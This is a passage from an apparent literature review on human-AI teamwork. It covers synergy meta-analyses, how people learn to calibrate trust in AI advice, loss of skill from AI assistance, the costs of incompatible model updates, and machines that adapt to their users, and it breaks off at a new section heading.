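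The second reading therefore explains these results better, but it leaves the argument from slow learning largely untested. The same problem could also arise in jobs that resemble the experiments. A doctor who rarely finds out which diagnoses were right is in much the same position as a participant without feedback, though she knows more about the task. Whether she learns slowly or lacks feedback, her hospital may lose accuracy by having her overrule a better program, but the remedy depends on the cause. If people are simply slow to learn, the hospital should consider taking her out of the decision, whereas if she lacks feedback, it could first try sending her the biopsy results.

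### Experiments with generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers and simple statistical models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers and extracting the numbers, and the system updates the analysis as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

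Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and worse than the better of their two members, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This loss is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that better AI models have not solved the problem and that people also need better ways of working with them.

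The estimate of synergy is much less certain than the estimate of augmentation, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the machine alone. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually take months or years to appear, so few can have tested the models of late 2026. AI agents gathered the data, and another agent from a different developer re-examined a small sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the initial selections and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results.

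In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues named creation tasks with generative AI as an especially promising area for synergy. The newer data better support their suggestion that people and AI handle different parts of a task. Experiments that divided the work this way had higher synergy than the rest (p = 0.031). The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, since they made many such comparisons and the divided tasks may have differed in other ways.

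Conversation with the machine may also make a difference. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, so the team did better than GPT-4o alone, even though GPT-4o was more accurate than the people. Few of the older experiments found this. Working with Llama raised accuracy by about 16 points, even though Llama was less accurate than the people.

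Unlike participants who only saw advice, people who conversed with the model also improved on questions it could not answer alone. A person who can ask for the steps of a calculation can check them, and so depends less on knowing how reliable the model is in general. That would reduce how much they have to learn about the machine before working with it. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people whose messages showed more attention to what information the model had or needed benefited more from it, while those who were best at solving problems alone were not always best with the AI. Part of the gain may arise because a person who asks several questions gives the model more than one attempt.

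It is doubtful that the same advantage would survive with stronger models. Adding the gains to people's own accuracy puts the teams at about 72% with Llama and 80% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone was 32 points more accurate than Llama, but the team using it was only 8 points more accurate. If that rate continued, the machine would match the team at about 82% accuracy. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 very probably score above 82% on multiple-choice questions like these.

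## Experiments that follow people as they learn

To tell whether a team improves with practice, researchers must compare its early results with its later ones. Berger and colleagues found that few have done so. A person who works with a machine can improve in two ways. *Learning about the AI* means learning when its advice is good, and so how much weight to give it. *Learning from the AI* means getting better at the task itself, so that the person's answers improve even without the machine. Nearly all the experiments that measure either kind of learning keep the machine the same throughout, so nobody has to learn again after an update.

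### Fifty cases with a confidence score

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment on how quickly 200 people learned about a machine. In each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The whole experiment typically took nine minutes. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour and the AI was right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

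Each participant had one of four machines. The table shows how confident each machine typically was, and how often participants judged its answers correctly.

| Machine | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, cases 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, cases 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
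| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who judged perfectly when to accept a machine's answer would have scored about 97% with any of the machines. People closed most of the gap to that score within 50 cases with the first three. With the overconfident machine, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten cases, but only 19% in the last ten.

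The reversed machine was much harder. Participants started below chance because they trusted high confidence, and 44% of them still got at most 60% of the last 20 cases right. With the other machines, fewer than 15% did that badly.

Li and Steyvers fitted a model that describes what each person believed after every case:

log-odds of trust = b + w × log-odds of confidence.

Trust is the probability the person assigns to the answer being right, and the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The person's general trust in the machine is b, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. On average, people began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65% and one of 90% as about 89%. After each case, both numbers shift in proportion to the person's surprise, the gap between their trust and what happened.

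At the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident machine, one wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers trust in the next 90%-confidence answer from 89% to 82%, and in the next 50%-confidence answer from 65% to 55%.

People who mastered the reversed machine ended with w far below zero, meaning they had learned to treat high confidence as a sign of a likely error. The rest ended with w near zero because they had stopped paying attention to the confidence but had not learned to interpret it in reverse. Both groups began with much the same belief, but after a wrong answer the successful learners changed w about 30 times as fast. An average adaptation speed can therefore hide large differences between users of the same machine.

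By the end, most participants could pick out the errors of a machine that was right only half the time, so they should score well above it. This is weak support for keeping a person in the team, because a programmer with the same feedback could have come close to a perfect score with a one-line rule, such as treating the overconfident machine's answers as wrong whenever its confidence is below 75%.

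People could also learn about this machine unusually quickly because it made so many errors. It made about 25 errors in 50 cases, whereas a machine that is right 90% of the time would take about 250 cases to make as many. Li and Steyvers also expect people to learn more slowly when feedback comes late or not at all.

### House prices and credit ratings

When the answer is a number, people can combine their own estimate with the machine's, and both kinds of learning affect the result. In an invented example, a machine's house-price estimates are typically off by $20,000 and a person's by $40,000 (both root-mean-square errors), and the errors are independent. If the person averages the two estimates, their average is typically off by $22,400, which is worse than the machine alone.

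A person who learned about the machine could reduce the weight on their own estimate from 50% to the ideal 20%, which would lower the team's error to $17,900. A person who learned from the machine could instead improve their own estimates until they were off by $30,000, and a plain average would then be off by $18,000. Either kind of learning would produce synergy instead of a loss.

But someone who learns from a machine may also pick up its mistakes. If the improved person's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the machine's, the plain average would be off by $21,800. Even the best possible weights would only reduce that to $19,600, hardly better than the machine alone.

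The two kinds of learning may also require different machines. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) had 288 people predict house prices with help from models that differed in complexity and in how much of their reasoning people could see. People learned the most about pricing houses from transparent models, especially those with few elements in their rules. But they gave better weight to advice from models that were opaque, or transparent but more complex, because they were less inclined to discount it without good reason. They may have discounted the simple transparent models more because a simple rule is easier to find fault with.

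Participants who were poor at the task did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, which helped with both kinds of learning. The strongest participants did best with an opaque model. They had less to learn from any model and were the most likely to dismiss good advice. These results only compare kinds of machine, so they don't show whether any of the teams beat the machine alone.

People can remain reluctant to move away from their first estimates for a long time. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies by Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and colleagues in which people rated the credit of companies over 30 rounds in three sessions. Participants made an estimate, saw the AI's, decided whether to change their own, and were then told how accurate both estimates had been. One version of the AI relied only on data, and another also learned from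 the user's pattern of ratings.

Accuracy rose from session to session. Participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's, a sign that they were learning from it, and they came to rely on its advice more. Yet most final answers fell between the participant's first estimate and the AI's, and closer to the participant's. Participants who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors, which suggests that the typical participant was still giving its advice too little weight at the end. If so, these teams were probably no more accurate than the AI alone.

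People held on to their first estimate slightly more when the advice came from another person than when it came from the AI, so the habit is not specific to machines. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants. Seeing the company's rating from the year before made people follow the AI more only when that rating was close to the AI's advice. When the two conflicted, people went back to their own intuition.

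### Trainees and lung scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a diagnostic program could make people better at diagnosis. The study took place at a large teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. After an hour's lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, the trainees judged whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer. The program marked the suspicious spot, listed its measurements and gave a probability of cancer. Surgery or three years of follow-up had established the true answers, and the program alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%).

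In the first experiment, the researchers divided 336 trainees into four groups. The last column gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three trainees, which they calculated for every possible trio in a group.

| When trainees had the program | Accuracy of one trainee | Cancers missed | Accuracy of three trainees' vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 21% | 70.5% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 25% | 73.3% |
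| For the 30 scans only | 75.5% | 29% | 82.6% |
| Both times | 81.3% | 17% | 88.8% |

Trainees who saw the program's output in the workshop later did 3 points better without it, so they had learned from it. Among people who had the program for the 30 scans, the workshop also raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.3%. However, no group of individual trainees matched the program.

By the counting rule for yes-or-no questions, trainees do worse than the program alone when the right answers they overrule outnumber the errors they correct. Trainees who had the program in both the workshop and the 30 scans corrected 3.3 of its 5 errors on average but overruled 3.9 of its 25 right answers, so they ended slightly behind it. Those who had it only for the 30 scans corrected just as many errors but overruled 5.7 right answers. Using the program in the workshop taught trainees to accept its right answers but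 didn't improve their ability to catch its errors.

He and colleagues are more optimistic about this. They also counted the program as diagnosing cancer only when it gave a probability of at least 95%, which makes it wrong on 13 scans. Trainees from the workshop rejected 81% of these wrong answers, compared with 71% for the others. But at least eight of the 13 scans were cancers to which the program had given a probability between 50% and 95%. Trainees who "rejected" its answer on those scans were agreeing with the probability shown on their screens.

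The vote of three trainees beat the program by more than 5 points. Trainees who had the program for the 30 scans made more varied errors than those who did not, even though they all used the same program. Their votes came within about 2 points of the score they would have reached if their errors had been fully independent, compared with 5 or 6 points for the other groups. A hospital would need three trainees per scan to get this result. The trios existed only in the calculation, so nobody knows whether discussion would have helped or hurt.

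Trainees who had the program only for the 30 scans were more accurate than those who never had it because they raised far fewer false alarms, but they also missed more cancers (29% compared with 21%). In a real clinic, the additional missed cancers could easily outweigh the gain in accuracy.

The second experiment tested whether trainees learn while they work. One group had the program for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. On the last 15 scans they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the program. A third group, which saw only the marked spot and the probability, and only in the workshop, scored 82.4%. This suggests people can learn from labelled examples even when the program does not list the features behind its result.

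The figure of 87.7% can't be compared directly with the program's 83.3% because the two cover different scans. The last 15 scans may have been easier, since trainees without the program scored 10 points higher on them than a similar group had scored on all 30 in the first experiment.

### When help gets in the way of learning

In other experiments, people learned less when they had help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved 5 to 12 practice problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone.

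| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened everyone on unaided problems beforehand, and the loss shrank from 16 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer significant either, though it reappeared in the reading experiment.

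How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well before the practice problems, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may just have been less motivated. Pay did not depend on getting the problems right, which gave people little reason to persist once the help was gone.

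The same pattern appeared among professionals. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Anthropic reports that, among the 52 mostly junior engineers who took part, those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, while those who wrote the code by hand scored 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on a task of roughly 25 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

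The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to supervise a machine that writes it. The engineers without the assistant had made more mistakes during the task, and the researchers suspect that fixing these taught them how to find errors. Scores again varied widely with how engineers used the assistant. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. These groups are so small that the difference is only weak evidence that the way engineers used the assistant affected their scores.

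These tests came minutes after the help ended, but the effect can last longer. In a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than other students, and the difference remained weeks after the training. One student remarked that asking for help would not win games against people later, yet students kept asking for it in difficult positions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores in maths practice by 48%, but the students who had used it then scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it.

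In most of these studies, people gained a new skill more slowly rather than losing one they already had. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) shows this with logic puzzles in which 124 people arranged six objects in order from a set of clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could accept a small penalty to see where one object belonged, then alone again. They saw the correct solution after every puzzle.

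People who never asked for help nearly doubled their speed in about half an hour of practice, from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects a minute. The average rate rose by 1.95 among people with no access to help, 1.66 among those for whom help was expensive and 1.32 among those for whom it was cheap. The evidence for this difference is weak, but the people with cheap help were clearly slower in the final phase, taking 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92, though they were just as accurate.

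Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before making a request predicted how much they improved. The number of requests did not, after controlling for initial ability and independent effort. People's results with the machine also overstated how well they would later do alone. A manager who sees only the team's results could therefore miss a problem with the person's skills.

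### What lost skill costs a team

A person's ability to do the work unaided matters even when the machine stays available, because that skill allows them to catch the machine's errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, a person who was right on 70% and settled 85% of disagreements correctly gave the team 19 more right answers than the 90% accurate machine alone.

Now suppose that years of convenient help leave the person right on only 60% of cases. The person and the machine then disagree on 420 cases instead of 340. Even if the person still settles 85% of these correctly, the team gets only 897 right, 3 fewer than the machine alone. The person would probably also become worse at settling disagreements. The team's accuracy has fallen by only about 2 points, so nobody may notice, but having the person there no longer improves accuracy.

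Slow learning can therefore come partly from how the team works. A person who copies the machine makes the team more accurate now but may add nothing to it later. The model by Noti and colleagues shows the same trade-off, with a doctor who never learns to read a test that the algorithm left out.

The medical trainees may have learned from their program because, as He and colleagues point out, they still had the scan in front of them and had to reach a diagnosis themselves, with a prize for the top 3%. Someone can copy the answer to a fraction problem without looking at the fractions. The comparison groups may also matter. People who solved fractions without the AI saw the correct solution after each mistake, so they learned something from working alone, while trainees who read scans alone apparently had no such answers to learn from.

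Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Do We Learn From Each Other*, ran three experiments on classifying emotions and also concluded that people and machines do not automatically learn from each other. The AI's type of feedback and the order in which the person and the AI worked could help some people and hold others back, depending on how reflective they were.

### Flying a spacecraft with Alice

All these tasks let people stop and think, but the one in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) does not. Teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled speed. Each had only a partial view, and the flight ended if the craft hit or missed a ring. Teams flew in three sessions at least a day apart and saw after each flight whether they had succeeded.

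Ten teams had three newcomers each. In another 12, two newcomers flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI that could talk and cooperate. Alice was really an experimenter speaking through a voice changer. The teams with Alice steered through fewer rings overall than the all-newcomer teams, even though the experimenter knew the task well.

The gap grew with experience. It was not significant in the first session (p = 0.11) but was clear in the second (p = 0.003) and third (p = 0.001). People's trust in Alice also rose with each session, and by the third they rated Alice about as helpful as other teams rated their human pilot. Alice's teammates talked less than people in the all-human teams and pressed their controls more often, perhaps to make up for faults they expected in a machine.

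Qin and colleagues conclude that human teams benefit more from experience than teams with Alice do. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither type of team improved significantly over the three sessions. The researchers also ran all the human teams first instead of assigning people at random, and they could use only 10 of the 23 human teams they recruited, compared with 12 of the 13 teams with Alice. Alice used an ordinary monitor while everyone else wore a headset, which may have made her a worse pilot than her experience would suggest.

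No AI took part, so the experiment cannot show how a team compares with a machine alone. At most it shows that believing a partner is a machine can slow a team down, even when the partner is a skilled human. But the teams with Alice may instead have fallen behind because two people had to do all the adapting. The experimenter had trained to play Alice the same way on every flight, whereas the third newcomer in a human team was learning alongside the other two and could adjust to them.

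## Experiments in which the AI changes or adapts

A person who has spent months learning where a machine errs may have to start again when its developer updates it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who finds a diagnostic program especially helpful with her older patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds new mistakes on older patients, the group for which she has learned to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether an update that improves the machine can make the team worse. They describe it more briefly in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

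### A game with an assistant called Marvin

Players watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and decided whether each one was defective. An AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an answer. Players could accept it or press "compute", which always produced the right answer but paid nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

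Someone who accepted every suggestion would therefore average

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

per object, no more than someone who always pressed compute. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin erred. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. A player who knew this could compute the blue squares, accept the rest and earn 3.2 cents per object. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects unaided. The game measures learning about the AI and nothing else.

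*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used the same game to study what makes a machine's errors hard to learn. It describes one player whose Marvin was wrong about small circles. After an expensive mistake, she began to compute small red circles but kept making mistakes on small blue ones. She learned to compute those too, made one more mistake on a red one, and then realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

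Players generally earned less when they could see more features of each object, since there were more possible rules to consider. They also earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles". Irregular errors could do even more harm. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never about the others, the share of players who chose the best action rose during the game. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, that share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting Marvin's answer on those other objects then earned 1 cent on average instead of 4.

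These results probably overstate how fast people learn. The researchers hired 25 people for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, to exclude anyone who wasn't trying. That may also have excluded the slowest learners.

### An update halfway through

In the main experiment, players judged 150 objects. After the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Different players got different updates:

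- *Same rule:* Marvin's errors still followed the rule that players had been learning.
- *Compatible:* Marvin made no new errors. If it had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares.
- *Incompatible:* Marvin was now wrong about some objects that it used to get right.

Bansal and colleagues found that compatible updates to the AI improved the team's score. Teams given incompatible updates scored lower than players who kept the 80%-accurate version throughout, because people had to learn the new rule.

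An outdated mental model can cost a player most of their earnings. Suppose that Marvin was wrong about 20 objects in every 100 and is now wrong about 15 different ones. A player who still follows the old rule earns nothing for computing the 20 objects that Marvin now gets right, earns 4 cents on each of 65 others and loses 16 cents on each of the remaining 15. The total is 20 cents per 100 objects, compared with 320 before the update. Copying Marvin blindly would now earn 100. After a compatible update, a player who ignored the change would still earn 320.

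### Measuring compatibility

A compatible update makes no errors on cases that the old version got right. Real updates rarely achieve this, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close they come with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means no new errors. An update with a high score can still cause a serious problem for a particular user. In the doctor's case, the old program would be correct for 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 980. Even if the old program had been correct for all 20 patients the new one gets wrong, the score would be 930/950, or 0.98. But if all 20 are older patients, the doctor may accept every error. The researchers therefore also define a *locally* compatible update, which makes no new errors in the cases where a given user has rightly trusted the machine.

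To see how compatible ordinary updates are, they trained programs on 200 real cases and then trained new versions on 5,000. The table gives each version's AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to someone who reoffended, defaulted on a loan or died than to someone who did not.

| Prediction | Type of program | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
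| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

All the new versions ranked people better, but they got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old versions had got right. The score of 0.40 is strange because a new version that keeps only 40% of the old one's right answers can be right more often overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. If the old version was right for 625 of 1,000 patients, the new one was right for 250 of those and at most the other 375, which again makes 625. Yet the new version's AUC was higher. The new versions were also trained on 25 times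 as much data, which is a bigger change than many updates involve.

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing what they train it to minimise. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which is large when the program is confidently wrong. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = L + λ × D,

where D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. In their tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but pushing for high compatibility could reduce accuracy a lot.

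### When an update pays

Whether an incompatible update is worth having depends on how long the new version stays in use. Suppose that relearning takes L cases (L now stands for a number of cases, not a loss), and that the team does worse than before by d on each of them. After that it does better than before by g on each case. The team has lost L × d by the time it has relearned, and needs L × d/g further cases to earn that back. The update therefore pays only if the next one is more than

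L × (1 + d/g)

cases away. With L = 50, d = 2 and g = 1, that is 150 cases. This is an illustration, not a measurement. It assumes that the person will take the next version anyway and will have just as much to relearn then, so the real choice is between updating now and waiting.

In the worst case for Marvin's players, d is 3 cents and g is only 0.2 cents, because the update raises a perfect player's earnings from 3.2 to just 3.4 cents per object. The break-even point is therefore 16 × L. With 75 objects left, a player would have had to learn the new rule within four objects to come out ahead. The experiment shows that an incompatible update can temporarily hurt a team, but its second half was probably too short to show whether the update would eventually have made up for the loss.

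*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between the start of 2026 and 22 September, an average of one every 19 days across the two companies. Someone who sticks to one product line has more time with each model. Anthropic's Opus models, for example, came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, about two months apart.

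Two months contain about 42 working days, so a person would need to handle at least four cases a day to pass 150 before the next Opus model arrived. Someone who moved to every new flagship from both companies would need to handle about 11 a day. A radiologist easily reads that many scans, but a lawyer may not draft that many contracts.

Many businesses switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the software company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the data come from a service that passes requests from companies' applications to AI models. The people who use those applications may not have chosen the new model, or even know that it has changed. Comparing models also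 takes time. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) cites a CNBC report in which Zhen Lu, head of the AI start-up Runpod, called "model fatigue" a real problem for business customers.

### How people respond to a better model

An update to the AI does not always make results worse at first. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. They each made at least ten attempts in up to 25 minutes. People using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than those using its predecessor, DALL-E 2.

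The researchers then fed the DALL-E 2 users' descriptions into DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from DALL-E 3 users writing descriptions that suited the newer model. People of all skill levels did this by trial and error within about 20 minutes.

In the break-even formula, d was negative here because old descriptions immediately worked better on the new model. Participants also had ideal feedback, with the target picture beside each attempt. But nobody switched models during the experiment, so the DALL-E 3 users had no old habits to unlearn. The result shows how much a team can lose by not adapting to a new model, but it is weaker evidence of how long people take to adapt after years with an old one.

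People may also fail to notice what has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. People can miss improvements too. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the software developer Willison (2026) recalls that two models released in November 2025 were only incremental improvements, but they made AI coding agents reliable enough for daily use. Many developers realised this only when they had time to experiment over the December holidays, so until then they were presumably still doing work that the agents could have done.

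### Machines that adapt to the person

When people are slow to learn how a machine works, it may help for the machine to learn about them. A simple attempt at this failed in the image experiment. A third group of participants used DALL-E 3 while another model, GPT-4, rewrote their descriptions without telling them. This reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%. The rewriting was meant to save effort, but participants could hardly learn to work around it when they didn't know it was happening.

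In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had more success by adapting the kind of help participants received. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For each choice, a program gave them a recommendation with a reason, the reason alone, a button to reveal both, or no help.

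The researchers trained this program on the answers of 142 earlier participants. They used reinforcement learning, which uses past results to find the action that works best in each situation. The situation included how well the person had done so far and their answers to a short questionnaire about how much they enjoyed thinking hard.

The first experiment tested the program on 316 people, and the second tested it on another 964. In both, people got more answers right with the program's help than when they were given a recommendation and a reason every time. In the first, those who enjoyed thinking hard were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, those who enjoyed it less were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. Neither type of person beat the AI in both experiments, so Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) somewhat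 overstated the results when it reported synergy "in many cases".

A bigger problem is that the researchers told the program whether the AI's recommendation was right, and the program learned to withhold help when the recommendation was wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, a system with this information could recommend the other set whenever its first answer was wrong and always be right. Even with this advantage, the teams fell well short of what was possible. If people had copied the AI whenever it was right and done as well as usual on the rest, they would have scored about 88% in the first experiment. The study shows that well-timed help can reduce over-reliance, but a real system would first have to detect its own errors.

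Another approach uses an AI to remove bad options but leaves the choice to the person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) explains that earlier systems of this kind, built for classification, removed the need for people to know when to trust the machine. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025), 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires. Those who chose from actions that an AI had narrowed down scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI alone. Because the AI was much better than unaided people, this is unusually good evidence against the argument that slow human learning makes the team worse than the machine. However, the gain over the AI was small and came in a game with rules that a computer can simulate.

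An AI that adapts to people also has to allow for how they will respond to its advice. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, show in a toy environment that suggesting the best action each time can leave people worse off than giving them no help. Suppose a mountain road is ten minutes faster than the main road if the driver follows all of a navigation app's instructions, but an hour slower if the driver starts ignoring them halfway. The app should suggest the main road to a driver who tends to do that.

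To know this, the app has to learn about the driver, and it gets new evidence only when the driver makes a trip. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a new user and has to discover which support suits them. Buçinca and colleagues partly avoided starting from nothing by using data from other people, which works when a new user resembles earlier ones.

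### When both sides adapt

A machine that keeps adapting can also make itself harder to learn. Suppose a person and a machine jointly steer a cursor that is 10 millimetres to the right of its target. Either could move it 10 millimetres left and hit the target. If both do so at once, the cursor ends up 10 millimetres too far left, and if both correct that fully, it returns to where it started. They can go on like this forever. If each corrects half the error, they hit the target at the first attempt. More generally, if the person corrects a share a of the error at each step and the machine a share b, the remaining error is

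new error = (1 − a − b) × old error.

The cursor settles on the target only if a + b is between 0 and 2, so two partners who would each do well alone can fail together because their combined reaction is too strong.

A brain-machine interface uses software called a decoder to turn brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The user learns to control the decoder while the decoder adapts to the user. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, a review, reports that completely retraining the decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, but that people develop much the same skill with an occasionally adjusted decoder as with a fixed one. The review also cites models in which the user and decoder together become unstable if their learning rates do not match.

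A new language model is more like a full retraining than an occasional adjustment, but it arrives every month or two rather than every day. People may cope better with it because the changes are less frequent and because they can read about what has changed, which someone learning to move a cursor by thought cannot do.

A fast machine doesn't always unsettle a slower partner. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people make a bar on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse or touching the screen. The bar's height depended on the person's action, h, and on a hidden action by the machine, m. The machine was trying to minimise something else:

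½m² − hm + h².

For any given h, this is smallest when m = h, so the machine did best by matching the person. The researchers varied how fast the machine moved towards h.

When the machine barely adapted, the pair settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own action. When it adapted quickly, they settled at a point that was better for the person. A machine that adjusts to each move almost at once is easy to steer because the person immediately sees the full effect of each choice.

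With another 20 people, the machine learned how to respond to the person instead of just matching them. It tried slightly different ways of responding and moved towards those that gave it better results. People still made the best choices open to them, but the outcome shifted towards the machine's ideal and left them worse off. So when both sides adapt, the result depends on the machine's goal and method as well as its speed. The same method could help both sides in a team with a shared goal, but it might not in a product that aims to keep people using it.

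It can also be hard to tell whether the user or the decoder did the learning. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* points out that both may change and still do no better than if only one had. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) examines a common way of measuring the user's part, in which researchers estimate how muscle signals relate to the positions of the cursor and the target, and treat changes in this relation as evidence that the user has adapted. But a new decoder sends the cursor to different positions, so the estimate may change even if the user's habits have not. Researchers could separate the user's learning from the decoder's by giving the adapted decoder to a newcomer and a fresh decoder to the experienced user.

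## Tests on professional and complex work

Doctors, stock managers and programmers have expertise that online workers judging hotel reviews lack, so their teams with machines might do better. Testing this requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, but many studies of professional work leave one of these out. A study that doesn't test the machine alone can show augmentation (the team beats the person) but not synergy (the team beats both), while one that doesn't test the team can only compare the person with the machine.

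### Ordering clothes for a shop

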